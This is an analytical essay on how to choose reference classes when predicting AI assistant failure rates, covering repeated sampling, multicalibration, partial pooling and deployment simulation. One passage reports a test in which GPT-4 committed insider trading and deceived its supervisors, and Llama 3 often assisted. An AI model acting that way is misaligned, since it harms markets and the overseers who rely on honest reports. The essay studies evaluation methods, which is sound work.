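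Always preferring a narrower class eventually leads to a class with one member. The first estimate in the Shonubi case, which multiplied the heroin from one trip by eight, used such a class. No one else's data could match Shonubi's case more closely, but we can't tell from one weighing how much the amount varied from trip to trip.

A class can also be narrow and well sampled but misleading because it was defined using the results. For example, a class made up of the next request to arrive and all the test requests that the assistant answered correctly would suggest that the assistant almost never fails. A developer can make a milder, less obvious version of this mistake by searching the results for a slice with few failures and then finding a description that fits. Among hundreds of possible slices, some will have few failures by luck. A reasonable safeguard is to define classes only by features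 that are visible before the answer is graded, and to run new tests on any slice chosen after looking at the results.

### Running one prompt many times

For most events, the narrowest reference class has no useful statistics. Loui notes that the class of baseball games identical to tomorrow's game has only one member, and anyone who knew its result would not need a prediction. Language models are an exception, because a developer can rerun the same prompt as often as it likes. If the model fails on 4 of 100 runs, the developer can estimate that prompt's failure probability at 4%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 9.9%.

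*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) builds a test method on this possibility. The method is named after the stress tests that engineers use to make electronic parts fail sooner. Broadwater took about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark of mostly harmful requests that a model should refuse. Four models answered each prompt three times, as in an ordinary benchmark. They then answered each one 100 times at temperature 0, which makes a model's word choice least random, and 50 or 20 times at higher temperatures. Another model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers.

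The small open models Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in the short test. In the long test, Gemma failed on 19.5% of its answers and GPT-OSS on 7.8%. The comparison depends heavily on the definition of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and answers that don't clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
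| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times can hide large differences between models. But the number of repetitions alone can't explain the gap between the two tests. The benchmark gives one point for a safe answer, half a point for one that doesn't clearly refuse, and nothing for a harmful or incoherent one. Scored this way, Gemma's answers in the long test would average about 0.88, and GPT-OSS's about 0.92. Three answers per prompt should give the same average as a hundred, with more noise, but with about 270 answers per model that noise should typically be less than 0.02. Some other difference between the two tests, perhaps in grading, probably accounts for much of the gap.

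Repetition reveals prompts on which a model fails only occasionally. A model with a 2% chance of failing a prompt will pass all three of three runs about 94% of the time, but all of a hundred runs only 13% of the time. As expected, every model in the study had a lower share of prompts with no failures in the long test. Broadwater also cites an experiment by Larsen (2025), in which models often switched between refusing and complying when the same harmful request was repeated with a different random seed or temperature. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse next time.

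The extra runs are cheap. Broadwater puts the cost of testing 225 prompts at about $0.06 per model with three answers per prompt and $0.95 with 50. Broadwater also found that the estimates changed little after 20 to 50 answers.

The main limit is the choice of prompts. Broadwater converts Gemma's 19.5% failure rate into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries, but that holds only if users send requests like the 90 test prompts, in the same proportions. Most people seldom ask for help with fraud or weapons. Broadwater accepts that the rates are conditional on the tested profile. The preliminary runs, also reported in a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), show how much they depend on it. On a separate set of safety prompts, Gemma failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Switching from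 that set to the main one changed its failure rate at temperature 0 by a factor of 3.5, far more than raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 did.

Most users will write prompts that nobody has tested, so repeated runs are most useful for prompts that will recur, such as a fixed instruction that a company's software sends every night. They are also useful for finding out whether a model's failures are spread over many prompts or concentrated in a few. A second run of the same prompt adds no information if 5% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, but it is as informative as a new prompt if every prompt fails 5% of the time.

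### Letting a statistical model choose the features

Edward Cheng, a legal scholar, proposed in 2009 that courts treat the choice of a reference class as a problem of model selection. Each feature that might define the class becomes a variable in a statistical model. In Shonubi's case, the model might predict the amount of heroin carried from variables such as a smuggler's age and citizenship. The variables in the best model then define the best class.

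To compare models, Cheng suggests the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and L is the highest probability the model can assign to the observed data by adjusting those quantities. A lower score is better, and an extra quantity improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

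For the assistant with 50 failures in 10,000 tests, 2 of them among 100 Danish requests, a model with a single failure rate has an AIC of 631.6. A model with one rate for Danish requests and another for the rest has a slightly lower AIC of 631.0, so by this criterion the developer should predict 2% for Danish requests. Kyburg's rule with 95% intervals gave 0.5% on the same data. If only one of the 100 Danish requests had failed, with the total still at 50, the single-rate model would have had the lower AIC, and the prediction would have been 0.5% under both methods.

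With plenty of data, the criterion also accepts an irrelevant yes-or-no feature about 16% of the time, so a developer who tries 100 such features one by one can expect to keep about 16 of them. The method still gives a court or a developer a reproducible way to choose among a few serious candidates, which is the situation in Shonubi's case. But it can only compare features that someone has proposed and recorded.

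Buchholz objects that if hundreds of features are relevant and the sample is small, a model that includes them all will overfit, meaning that it will fit chance patterns in the sample that don't recur. A criterion that prevents overfitting does so by leaving out relevant features, so the resulting class will not be homogeneous. He argues that the same is true of James Franklin's proposal to start with as many variables as possible and discard the irrelevant ones automatically.

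Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes escape this dilemma. Each feature in the data works like a condition for belonging to a class, so a network that takes in thousands of features starts from a very narrow class. A large number of examples provides the reliability that Reichenbach asked for. Training minimizes the network's errors on those examples, and if it fully succeeds, no relevant feature has been left out. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, also tends to settle on simple solutions that give irrelevant features little or no weight. The network would then use all and only the relevant features, as Salmon's homogeneity requires.

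The evidence for this is that large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. In older statistical theory, a perfect fit was a sign of overfitting. Belkin and colleagues, whom Buchholz cites, found in experiments that as a model grows, its errors on new data fall, then rise until it is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then fall again.

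Buchholz, whose main example is image classification, names two ways this can fail. Training may stop at a solution that is not the best one, and small changes to an input can make some networks give wrong answers. He also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, which a developer can't take for granted before a release.

Predicting a failure rate raises a further difficulty, because a network can be good at sorting pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and still give inaccurate probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) cites findings that large modern models in particular often need a separate correction before their probabilities match observed frequencies. A developer with 50 graded failures also has far fewer examples of the outcome it wants to predict than there are images in the collections on which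 such networks do well.

### When two models disagree

Different methods can give different answers from the same data, as Kyburg's rule and the AIC just did. Roth and Tolbert argue that when predictions cover many cases and there is enough data, two models cannot fit all the evidence equally well and still disagree about a large share of requests. Their argument uses multicalibration, a technique that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018.

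A model is consistent with a reference class if its average prediction for the class matches the share of the class that fails, within some tolerance. It is multicalibrated for a collection of classes if it is consistent with every one of them. The classes may overlap, and the developer doesn't have to decide which one is right.

1. Start with any model, for example one that predicts a 1% chance of failure for every request.
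2. Compare its average prediction with the observed rate in each class on the list. Suppose Danish requests make up 10% of traffic and fail 4% of the time.
3. Correct the model on a class where it is wrong, here by adding 3 percentage points to its prediction for every Danish request.
4. Go back to step 2, because the correction may have disturbed a class that overlaps with Danish requests, such as questions about drug doses.

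The process has to end because each correction reduces the average squared error by at least a fixed amount, and that error can't fall below zero. In the example, the first correction reduces it by 0.1 × 0.03², or 0.00009.

Suppose two models pass every check on the list, but their predictions often differ by more than the tolerance. Roth and Tolbert divide the requests where this happens into those where model A predicts the higher chance of failure and those where model B does. The larger group contains at least half of these requests, and the developer treats it as a new reference class. If A's predictions in that group average 10% and B's average 2%, the observed failure rate can't be close to both. A rate of 3% would count against A, 9% against B, and 6% against both. The developer corrects whichever model is wrong, which makes it more accurate, and repeats the procedure until the two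 rarely differ by more than the tolerance.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that for two models with a squared error of at most 0.1, about 800 rounds and 34,000 examples would be enough to make them agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases. These figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate only the scale. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how many features describe each case.

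This improves on choosing one class and defending it, because the disagreement shows where to look. But a tolerance of 5 percentage points is of little use for rare failures. If an assistant fails on 0.5% of requests, a model that predicts no failures and one that predicts a 4% chance of failure on every request already agree to within 5 points. With a tolerance of 0.1 points and a squared error of 0.005, the same formula gives an upper bound of nearly 7 billion examples. A method designed for rare events might need far fewer, but few developers could grade even a small fraction of that number.

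Two models can also agree and both be wrong, for example by giving 2% for a request whose real chance of failure is 20%. This can happen if such requests are too few, or too hard to pick out, to affect the classes that anyone has checked. Roth and Tolbert do not claim to have solved the problem for an individual case, and their method has no data to work with for Alfred at the rodeo.

### Trusting a single answer

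A person reading an assistant's answer usually wants to know whether to believe that particular answer. They could judge it by the reliability of the process that produced it, but that reliability depends on how the process is described, and the same process can be described in many ways. Epistemologists who define justified belief as belief produced by a reliable process face this difficulty for every belief. They call it the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set it out in detail in 1998.

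This is the reference class problem again, applied to processes instead of cases. When an assistant tells a Danish nurse the maximum daily dose of a drug, the process that produced the answer might be 99.5% reliable if we describe it as a language model answering a question, but only 80% reliable if we describe it as this assistant answering this exact prompt.

Salmon's rule, which is to use the broadest class that no relevant feature can split, doesn't help the nurse, because the answer's wording is itself a relevant feature. Once the class is narrowed to answers that give the same dose in reply to the same question, they are either all right or all wrong. Their reliability is then either 100% or 0%, and the nurse would have to know whether the answer was correct to find out how far to trust it.

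A more workable class uses only features the nurse can check before acting, such as the topic, the language and whether the answer cites a source that exists. The right class therefore depends on the person. A pharmacist who can see that the dose is written in the wrong units has a reason for doubt that the nurse may lack, so the two can reasonably trust the same answer to different degrees.

### Choosing the class by the decision

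Höltgen goes further and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On his account, no event has a single true probability. Every probability comes from a prediction method, which reduces a situation to certain features and then turns those features into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the rate. Höltgen says the figure was her risk relative to that method, and another method could have given her a different one.

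Calibration makes such numbers useful. A set of predictions is calibrated if they add up to the number of events that happen. For example, 1,000 requests with a predicted failure rate of 1% should contain 10 failures. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated on each group of cases with the same stakes, a person can work out in advance how well a policy will turn out overall. People should therefore choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the groups that matter for their decisions.

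When deciding which answers to check, a narrower class is useful only if it changes the decision. Suppose checking an assistant's answer takes one minute and catches every failure, while an unnoticed failure wastes 20 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 5%. If drug-dose questions are 10% of the traffic and fail 11% of the time, and everything else fails 1% of the time, the overall rate is 2%. Someone who knows only the overall rate will never check, and will lose 400 minutes per 1,000 requests. Someone who knows both rates will check only the drug-dose answers and lose 280 minutes, 100 on checking and 180 on other failures. Splitting the remaining requests into some that fail 0.5% of the time and others that fail 1.5% would improve the forecasts but wouldn't save any time, because both rates are below 5%.

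The overall rate of 2% is perfectly calibrated in this example, so calibration can't be the only standard. Höltgen accepts this and says predictions should also be informative enough to distinguish cases that call for different actions.

His argument is convincing against the idea that each request has one correct class, but less so as a claim that no problem remains. The developer still has to find a method that will be calibrated on drug-dose questions after release, which requires tests of such questions and some reason to think that later ones will resemble them. Höltgen shows that good calibration in the past is evidence of good calibration in the future when both sets of cases come from the same population, but whether they do is an empirical question that his theory can't settle.

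The answer also depends on there being many decisions. Over 1,000 requests, losses on some are offset by savings on others, and the user can roughly predict the total from a calibrated rate. A patient choosing a cancer treatment makes that decision once or a few times. Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to expect over so few decisions, and suggests that people in that position may have reason to be more cautious than they would be if they considered only the expected result.

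## Whether the spread of the sample matters more than specificity

The rules for choosing a reference class all select cases that resemble the one a developer wants to predict. A rival view is that the range of the tests matters more, and that a developer can trust a failure rate if it stays about the same in tests across many conditions of use. Suppose an assistant fails on about 1% of requests in each of thirty languages. On this view, the developer has good reason to expect a failure rate of about 1% in a thirty-first language, even though "requests in any language" is a very broad class.

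A developer who follows this view has to distinguish sample spread from variation between slices. Sample spread is how widely the tests range over the conditions of use, and the developer controls it by choosing the tests. Variation between slices is how much the failure rate differs between conditions. It depends on the system, so the developer can only measure it. Measuring it requires some sample spread, because tests in one language can't show whether the failure rate is different in others.

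### Keynes on the variety of instances

The economist John Maynard Keynes came close to the rival view in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). David Hume had asked how a hundred identical instances could support a conclusion that one doesn't. Keynes thought this would be a fair question if the instances really were identical. But they nearly always differ in some way, and each difference makes it less likely that the result depends on some feature they happen to share. He wrote that "for this reason only, new instances are valuable". Predictions from Newton's theory of the solar system come true thousands of times a day, but Keynes thought the theory's support came mainly from the variety of circumstances in which they do.

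By this standard, a developer learns little about how a language model handles other prompts from running one prompt a hundred times. But Keynes was discussing generalisations that a single exception would refute. A failure rate allows for exceptions, so repeated runs still have some value.

For predicting rates, Keynes recommended a method he credited to the German economist Wilhelm Lexis, who published it in the 1870s. Suppose a statistician adds up all the births in the world over the nineteenth century and calculates the share of boys. Keynes argued that this wouldn't justify a confident prediction about England next year, because the share might differ by time and place. He thought the statistician should first divide the births by date, place and any other feature assumed to be irrelevant. If the share is about the same in every part, the statistician has the beginning of an argument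 for ignoring those features.

### Two assistants with the same failure rate

Suppose a developer tests two assistants on 10,000 requests each, with 1,000 requests from each of ten slices that each make up 10% of use. Both assistants fail on 1% of the tests, but the steady assistant fails at the same rate in every slice, while the uneven one fails only on legal questions.

| | Steady assistant | Uneven assistant |
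|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on legal questions | 1% | 10% |
| Failure rate in the other nine slices | 1% | 0% |
| Overall rate if legal questions are 10% of use | 1% | 1% |
| Overall rate if legal questions are 30% of use | 1% | 3% |
| Overall rate if nobody asks legal questions | 1% | 0% |

The two sets of tests have the same sample spread and the same overall result. Only the variation between slices shows that one of the forecasts depends on what people ask. If the rates within slices stay the same, a change in the mix can't move the overall rate by more than

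share of use that moves × (highest slice rate − lowest slice rate)

Here 20% of use moves to legal questions and the gap between slices is 10 percentage points, so the limit is 2 points, which the uneven assistant reaches. For the steady assistant the gap is zero, so the developer doesn't need to know the future mix.

If all 10,000 tests of the uneven assistant had come from a single slice where it never fails, the developer would have seen no failures and could have calculated a 95% upper bound of about 0.03% on its failure rate. The failure rate in use would have been more than 30 times that bound.

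### Telling real variation from chance

Even when every slice has the same true failure rate, the observed rates will differ a little. Lexis therefore compared the observed differences with those that chance would produce:

Q = standard deviation of the slices' observed rates / standard deviation expected from chance

If every slice has n tests and the same failure rate r, the standard deviation expected from chance is √(r(1 − r)/n). With 1,000 tests per slice and a rate of 1%, that is about 0.3 percentage points. The uneven assistant's failure rates have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so Q is about 10 and chance is not a plausible explanation for the spread.

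For the steady assistant, Q should be near 1, and most slices should have between 7 and 13 failures. Exactly ten failures in every slice would be suspicious, because 100 failures falling at random among ten equal slices would split that evenly only about once in 40 million tries. Lexis took a Q well below 1 as a sign that the cases were not independent.

A Q close to 1 is weaker evidence than it looks when the slices are small. Keynes gives an example from Lexis's work on births between 1859 and 1871. Across 45 English registration districts, the ratio of boys to girls varied about as much as chance would predict. The yearly ratio for England as a whole seems steadier, staying between 103.5 and 104.7 boys per 100 girls, but Q was about 1.6 because, with some 730,000 births a year, chance should have produced even smaller differences.

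If a developer runs 100 tests per slice and the failure rate is 1%, chance alone typically moves a slice's observed rate by about a percentage point. So a slice that fails twice as often as the average would not stand out.

### Tests that use only one wording

A developer can run thousands of tests and still have almost no spread in the sample if every test uses the same wording. In 2024, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published a test prompt that puts a model under pressure to commit insider trading. GPT-4 did so and deceived its supervisors. Other researchers later wrote 200 prompts with the same meaning, in four groups of different lengths. They ran each of these prompts and the original 100 times on models from several developers.

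Meta's Llama 3 model assisted with the insider trading in more than 85% of runs of the published prompt, but in only about 1% of runs of shorter versions. Alibaba's Qwen 3 assisted in about 30% of runs when the prompt was slightly shorter than the original, and in none when it was much shorter. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run of every version.

A developer who had tested Llama 3 only on the published prompt and seen 85 violations in 100 runs would have calculated a 95% interval of about 76% to 91% for the violation rate. That is a good estimate for the published prompt. More runs would have narrowed the interval, but they would not have shown that Llama 3 usually refuses a shorter request.

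The explanation is uncertain. The published prompt may have entered the models' training data and affected their responses, although Scheurer and colleagues had marked their dataset with a string meant to keep it out. Rewordings of about the same length also drew more violations from Llama 3 and Qwen 3, so the exact text can't be the whole cause. This single scenario, chosen because it had already made a model misbehave, shows that one wording can be very unrepresentative, but not how often that happens.

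*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) covers a broader set of tasks. Karmakar and Chatterjee audited 15 small open-weight (downloadable) models and reported the effect of wording for the ten trained to follow instructions. Each model answered the same 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, using five prompt templates. For each model and benchmark, the researchers took the difference between its best and worst accuracy across four of the templates. They call this difference "prompt-perturbation spread", but it measures variation between slices, with each wording as a slice.

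On SST-2, a benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the difference ranged from 2.8 percentage points for one Qwen model to 91.6 points for a model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Larger models did not reliably vary less. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, varied by 8.4 points, while Mistral-7B, nearly twice the size, varied by 50 points.

The largest figure probably doesn't measure the model's ability to judge reviews. For accuracy to vary by 91.6 points, it must have been below 9% with at least one wording, whereas guessing would get about half the answers right. The DeepSeek model tends to write out its reasoning before it answers, so the scoring program may have failed to find many of its answers.

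Karmakar and Chatterjee confirmed a scoring fault of this kind in another part of the audit. The fifth template asked the models to reason step by step. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it appeared to cut the average accuracy of five models from 80% to 14%. The scoring program looked for the answer at the start of the reply, where the models had written words such as "Let" or "First". When the researchers changed only the scoring, average accuracy rose to 76% with one method and 81% with another. A developer who finds large variation between slices should therefore read some of the failures before concluding that the system is unsteady.

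### Letting a small slice borrow from the whole

Once a developer knows how much the slices vary, that figure can help to estimate the failure rate of a slice with few tests. Statisticians call the method partial pooling. The estimate is a compromise between the slice's own rate and the overall rate:

estimate = (failures in the slice + k × overall rate) / (tests in the slice + k)

The number k works like a set of extra tests that fail at the overall rate. If v is the standard deviation of the slices' true failure rates and r is the overall rate, then

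k = r(1 − r)/v² − 1

When the slices have similar failure rates, v is small and k is large, so the estimate for a small slice relies heavily on the overall rate. When the rates differ a lot, k is small and the estimate stays close to the slice's own observed rate. The developer estimates v by taking the variation in the observed rates and subtracting the amount expected from chance.

For the assistant that failed on 0.5% of all requests and on 2 of 100 Danish ones, k is about 1,240 if the true failure rates of its slices vary by about 0.2 percentage points. If they vary by about 1 point, k is about 49.

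| Slice | Its own rate | Estimate if slices vary by 0.2 points | Estimate if slices vary by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, 2 failures in 100 tests | 2% | 0.61% | 1.5% |
| Danish, 20 failures in 1,000 tests | 2% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Danish drug-dose questions, 0 failures in 5 tests | 0% | 0.50% | 0.45% |

The prediction from Kyburg's rule jumped from 0.5% with 100 Danish tests to 2% with 1,000. With partial pooling, the prediction moves gradually between those figures as tests accumulate. Partial pooling also avoids predicting that an assistant will never fail on drug-dose questions just because it passed five of them.

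The method works only as well as the estimate of v. A developer can estimate v fairly well from thirty slices, but an estimate from two or three is mostly a guess. The formula also treats the slices as interchangeable before testing. If the developer already has reason to think that Danish is harder for the assistant than other languages, pulling the Danish failure rate towards the average will make the estimate too low.

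### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* proposes HIP-LLM, a method that combines partial pooling with a description of how the model will be used. It sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python problems. The developer supplies the number of tests and successes in each subdomain, each subdomain's share of use, and a range of opinions about how reliable the model is and how similar the subdomains are.

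1. Choose one set of opinions from the range.
2. Estimate the success rate of each subdomain by partial pooling. Subdomains borrow only from others in the same domain, on the assumption that success at coding reveals little about success at, say, law.
3. Weight the estimates by their shares of use and add them up, first for each domain and then for the whole model.
4. Repeat with many other sets of opinions and keep the lowest and highest results.

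The output is a band of probabilities for the success rate, or for completing a given number of tasks without a failure.

The "imprecise" in HIP-LLM's name refers to the range of starting opinions. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10. Someone who starts out as if they had already seen one head and three tails would estimate the chance of heads at 4 in 14, or 29%. Starting with three heads and one tail instead would give 6 in 14, or 43%. (The paper gives 31% to 38%, apparently by mistake.) HIP-LLM reports the whole range instead of choosing one starting point. The range shrinks as the number of tosses grows.

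The researchers tried the method on four commercial models with two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H. They had no records of real use, so they set each benchmark's share in proportion to its size, then varied the shares to test how much the results depended on them. GPT-4o failed on 9% of BoolQ questions and 45% of RACE-H questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 10% and 16%. If RACE-H made up 10% of reading tasks, the overall failure rates would be 13% for GPT-4o and 11% for Sonnet. If it made up 90%, they would be 41% and 15%. A company that compared the models on the first mix would find them nearly equal, and might not foresee how much more often GPT-4o would fail if its users' tasks became more like RACE-H.

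That clearly shows how the mix matters, but it may not be reliable evidence about GPT-4o. The paper's accuracies and default shares give GPT-4o an overall success rate of about 68%, yet the paper's forecast is roughly 80% or higher for all four models.

To check accuracy, the researchers simulated a system with a known success rate of 58.6% and compared HIP-LLM with three simpler methods. On the smaller simulated test, with 1,900 cases and the correct shares of use, HIP-LLM's estimates were off by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the starting opinions. A basic method with no pooling was off by 0.8 points. When the researchers instead used shares proportional to the number of tests, the errors were 1.1 to 1.5 points for HIP-LLM and 1.3 for the basic method. HIP-LLM was therefore not clearly more accurate than the basic method, and using the correct shares improved accuracy more than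 using the more elaborate method did.

The larger simulation, with ten times as many cases, is harder to interpret. The basic method's error was slightly larger with the correct shares than with the wrong ones, which could easily happen by chance in a single simulated dataset. Two of the ranges the paper reports for HIP-LLM's median estimate also lie entirely outside the 90% intervals it reports for the same estimates. A median lies inside such an interval, so at least some of these numbers must be wrong.

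The experiments also provide little evidence about the value of partial pooling. Each domain had only two subdomains, too few to measure how much subdomains vary. The default settings gave k an expected value of at most 25 before testing, so pooling had little effect on the estimates for subdomains with hundreds or thousands of tests. The method's advantage is that it shows how much a forecast depends on opinion when tests are scarce. But it assumes that every task starts in a fresh conversation, which rules out many uses of agents unless the developer treats a whole session as one task.

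### Replies from the side of specificity

Wide coverage can distort the overall failure rate if the mix of tests doesn't match use. Suppose legal questions make up 1% of what people ask the uneven assistant but 10% of the tests. The failure rate is then 1% in the tests but 0.1% in use. As with debug tests, the developer can correct this by reweighting, but only if it knows each slice's share of use.

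The distortion can be extreme when a few common cases make up most of the use. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) cites an analysis of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, in which 100,000 of the 3.46 million distinct words accounted for nearly 99% of the text. If a developer tested a text-to-speech model on an even sample of the distinct words, about 97% of the tests would be on words that make up roughly 1% of the text.

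Talwar also gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot. Many users will ask it how much a monthly pass costs, so the tests should include that question even if it is widespread online and in the model's training data. Developers often remove such questions because a model may have memorised the answers. Talwar calls this counter-productive for predicting performance in use, since a memorised answer is still correct. The insider-trading prompt is different because few users would send it. A test that used only that prompt would have no sample spread and would not resemble ordinary use.

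Another reply is that a failure rate can be steady across every slice the developer has tested and still vary across slices nobody has thought of. The assistant whose failures depended on the combination of language and attached file looked steady when the developer checked one feature at a time. Similarly, in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, the Qwen model whose accuracy varied by only 2.8 points across wordings on SST-2 varied by 61 points on AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic. Anyone who inferred from the film reviews in SST-2 that the model would be steady on news would have been badly wrong. Keynes accepted that "some measure of doubt must remain" however many ways a statistician divides the data.

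This reply is weaker against a random sample of real use than against conditions the developer has listed, because a random sample also includes slices the developer didn't list. But the sample doesn't show which slices those are, and it can't include conditions that arise only after release. A developer who has seen a steady failure rate in thirty languages has some evidence about the next language, but not about what will happen when the assistant gains access to customers' accounts.

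Testing a wide range of uses also doesn't help someone whose own kind of use is the exception, such as a person asking the uneven assistant a legal question.

### Where the two views agree and differ

Both sides have the same idea of a perfect reference class. Keynes reports a definition by the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, who developed Lexis's work, in which a rate has a "definitive interpretation" if it would be the same in every part of the class, no matter how the class is divided. This is very close to what Salmon later called a homogeneous class. Finding a steady rate across many divisions is evidence that a class is homogeneous.

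Salmon's rule and Keynes's also agree in the clear cases. If the system fails at about the same rate on every large slice, both allow the developer to use the overall figure. If it fails ten times as often on one large slice as on the rest, Keynes would conclude that the developer had overlooked a relevant feature, and the developer should report that slice separately. The usefulness of a narrower class therefore depends on how much failure rates vary between slices, and a developer can't measure that variation with narrow tests alone.

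The two sides disagree about what to predict for small slices and where to run the next tests. If 2 of 100 Danish requests failed, a follower of Reichenbach who considers 100 tests enough would predict a 2% failure rate. Someone who had seen nearly the same lower rate in every other language would suspect chance and predict closer to 0.5%. Partial pooling gives a reasonable prediction between the two when there are enough slices to estimate how much they vary.

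Suppose the developer of the uneven assistant can run 1,000 more tests. Running them all on legal questions would reduce the margin of error on the 10% failure rate there from about 1.9 percentage points to 1.3. Running ten in each of 100 untried conditions would leave that margin unchanged, but would almost certainly expose any condition in which the assistant fails half the time. The developer should run more legal tests if the next customer is a law firm, but should usually test the untried conditions if it doesn't know who the next customers will be.

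## Collecting test prompts that represent future use

A developer that doesn't know who its next customers will be can write test prompts itself, collect real prompts that caused failures in the past, sample recent use at random, or use conversations that other people have made public. Each source gives a failure rate for a different reference class.

### Four sources of prompts

| Source | How a prompt gets into the test | What the failure rate describes |
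|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by people or by a model | A tester thinks of the situation | Situations testers thought of, in the proportions they chose |
| Real prompts chosen for past failures | An earlier model failed on it | Requests that earlier models found hard |
| Uniform sample of recent traffic | Chance | The part of recent use that the developer can sample |
| Public chat logs | A user agreed to publish the conversation | Use of an older service by people willing to share it |

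Prompts written specifically for testing are the best way to cover rare and serious situations, which a random sample may well miss. Written tests can also adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes simulated users that adapted in this way during long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance.

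As with debug tests, a developer can't assume that the failure rate on testers' prompts will hold in ordinary use. Testers also can't write prompts for failures they haven't imagined. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some of these failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

Prompts chosen because they caused past failures, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, are real but cover only hard cases. Williams and colleagues report GPT-5.4's failure rates on these prompts and in use, shown here on the same scale.

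| Kind of failure | Per 100,000 Challenging Prompts | Per 100,000 replies in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16,900 | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110.2 | about 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 11.4 | 0 |

No single factor converts one column of rates into the other. Dividing the rates on Challenging Prompts by 330 works for harassment, but it would give about 51 violent replies per 100,000, nearly four times the real figure. It would also give about 20 replies with disallowed sexual content per 100,000, less than a fifth of the real figure. The test found no failures for non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with crimes such as fraud, although such failures did occur in use.

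Choosing prompts because an older model failed on them can also make a new model look better than it is. Two assistants might each fail on 1% of ordinary prompts, with failures that are unrelated. If a developer tests both on prompts where the older one always fails, the newer one will fail only about 1% of the time, even though the two are equally reliable in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar reason for two older models' low scores on a set of attack prompts that the company had designed to defeat earlier models.

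Users sometimes select the test prompts by reporting errors. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. Its replies contained an error 3% less often than GPT-5.4's. But a conversation is included only if someone notices the error and reports it, so the test set leaves out wrong answers that convinced everyone who read them.

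### How deployment simulation works

A uniform sample gives every eligible message the same chance of selection, whether or not it has caused trouble. Williams and colleagues use a uniform sample in deployment simulation, a method that OpenAI piloted when it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and described in full that June. The method has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from an earlier model's recent traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. What remains is the prefix.
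2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle the grading instructions for every kind and freeze them. Then count how often each kind occurs. Its share of the new replies is the predicted failure rate.
5. If the company releases the model, run the same graders on its real traffic and compare the results.

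For example, a user asks for a soup recipe, gets one, asks the assistant to double the quantities, and then thanks it. If the random draw picks the user's second message, the prefix contains the request for a recipe, the old model's recipe and the request to double it. The new model writes only the doubled version, so the old model's recipe stays in the conversation, along with any mistakes in it.

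Drawing test prompts at random from users' messages gives a failure rate per reply. It doesn't show what share of users will encounter a failure, because someone who sends 100 messages a week is 100 times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who sends one.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for replies by model X to prefixes from model Y's traffic. The arrow points from the model that writes the replies to the source of the conversations, so 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had been having with GPT-5.2. In terms of the operational profile, the simulation estimates

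rate(X → Y) = Σ p_Y(h) × q_X(h)

and the rate after release will be

rate(X) = Σ p_X(h) × q_X(h)

Here h is a prefix, p_Y(h) and p_X(h) are its shares of the old and new models' traffic, and q_X(h) is the chance that the new model's reply to it is a failure. The forecast combines the new model's failure rates with the old model's mix of conversations. If the test environment works like the real product, the only systematic errors left come from grading and from changes in that mix.

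The mix of prompts depends partly on the old model. Some models ask users for needless confirmation before doing a task, which Williams and colleagues count as a kind of misbehaviour. Traffic from such a model will contain many conversations in which the user has just typed something like "yes, go ahead". A new model that does the task without asking will seldom receive those messages in use, but the simulation will still include them. The simulation also stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates.

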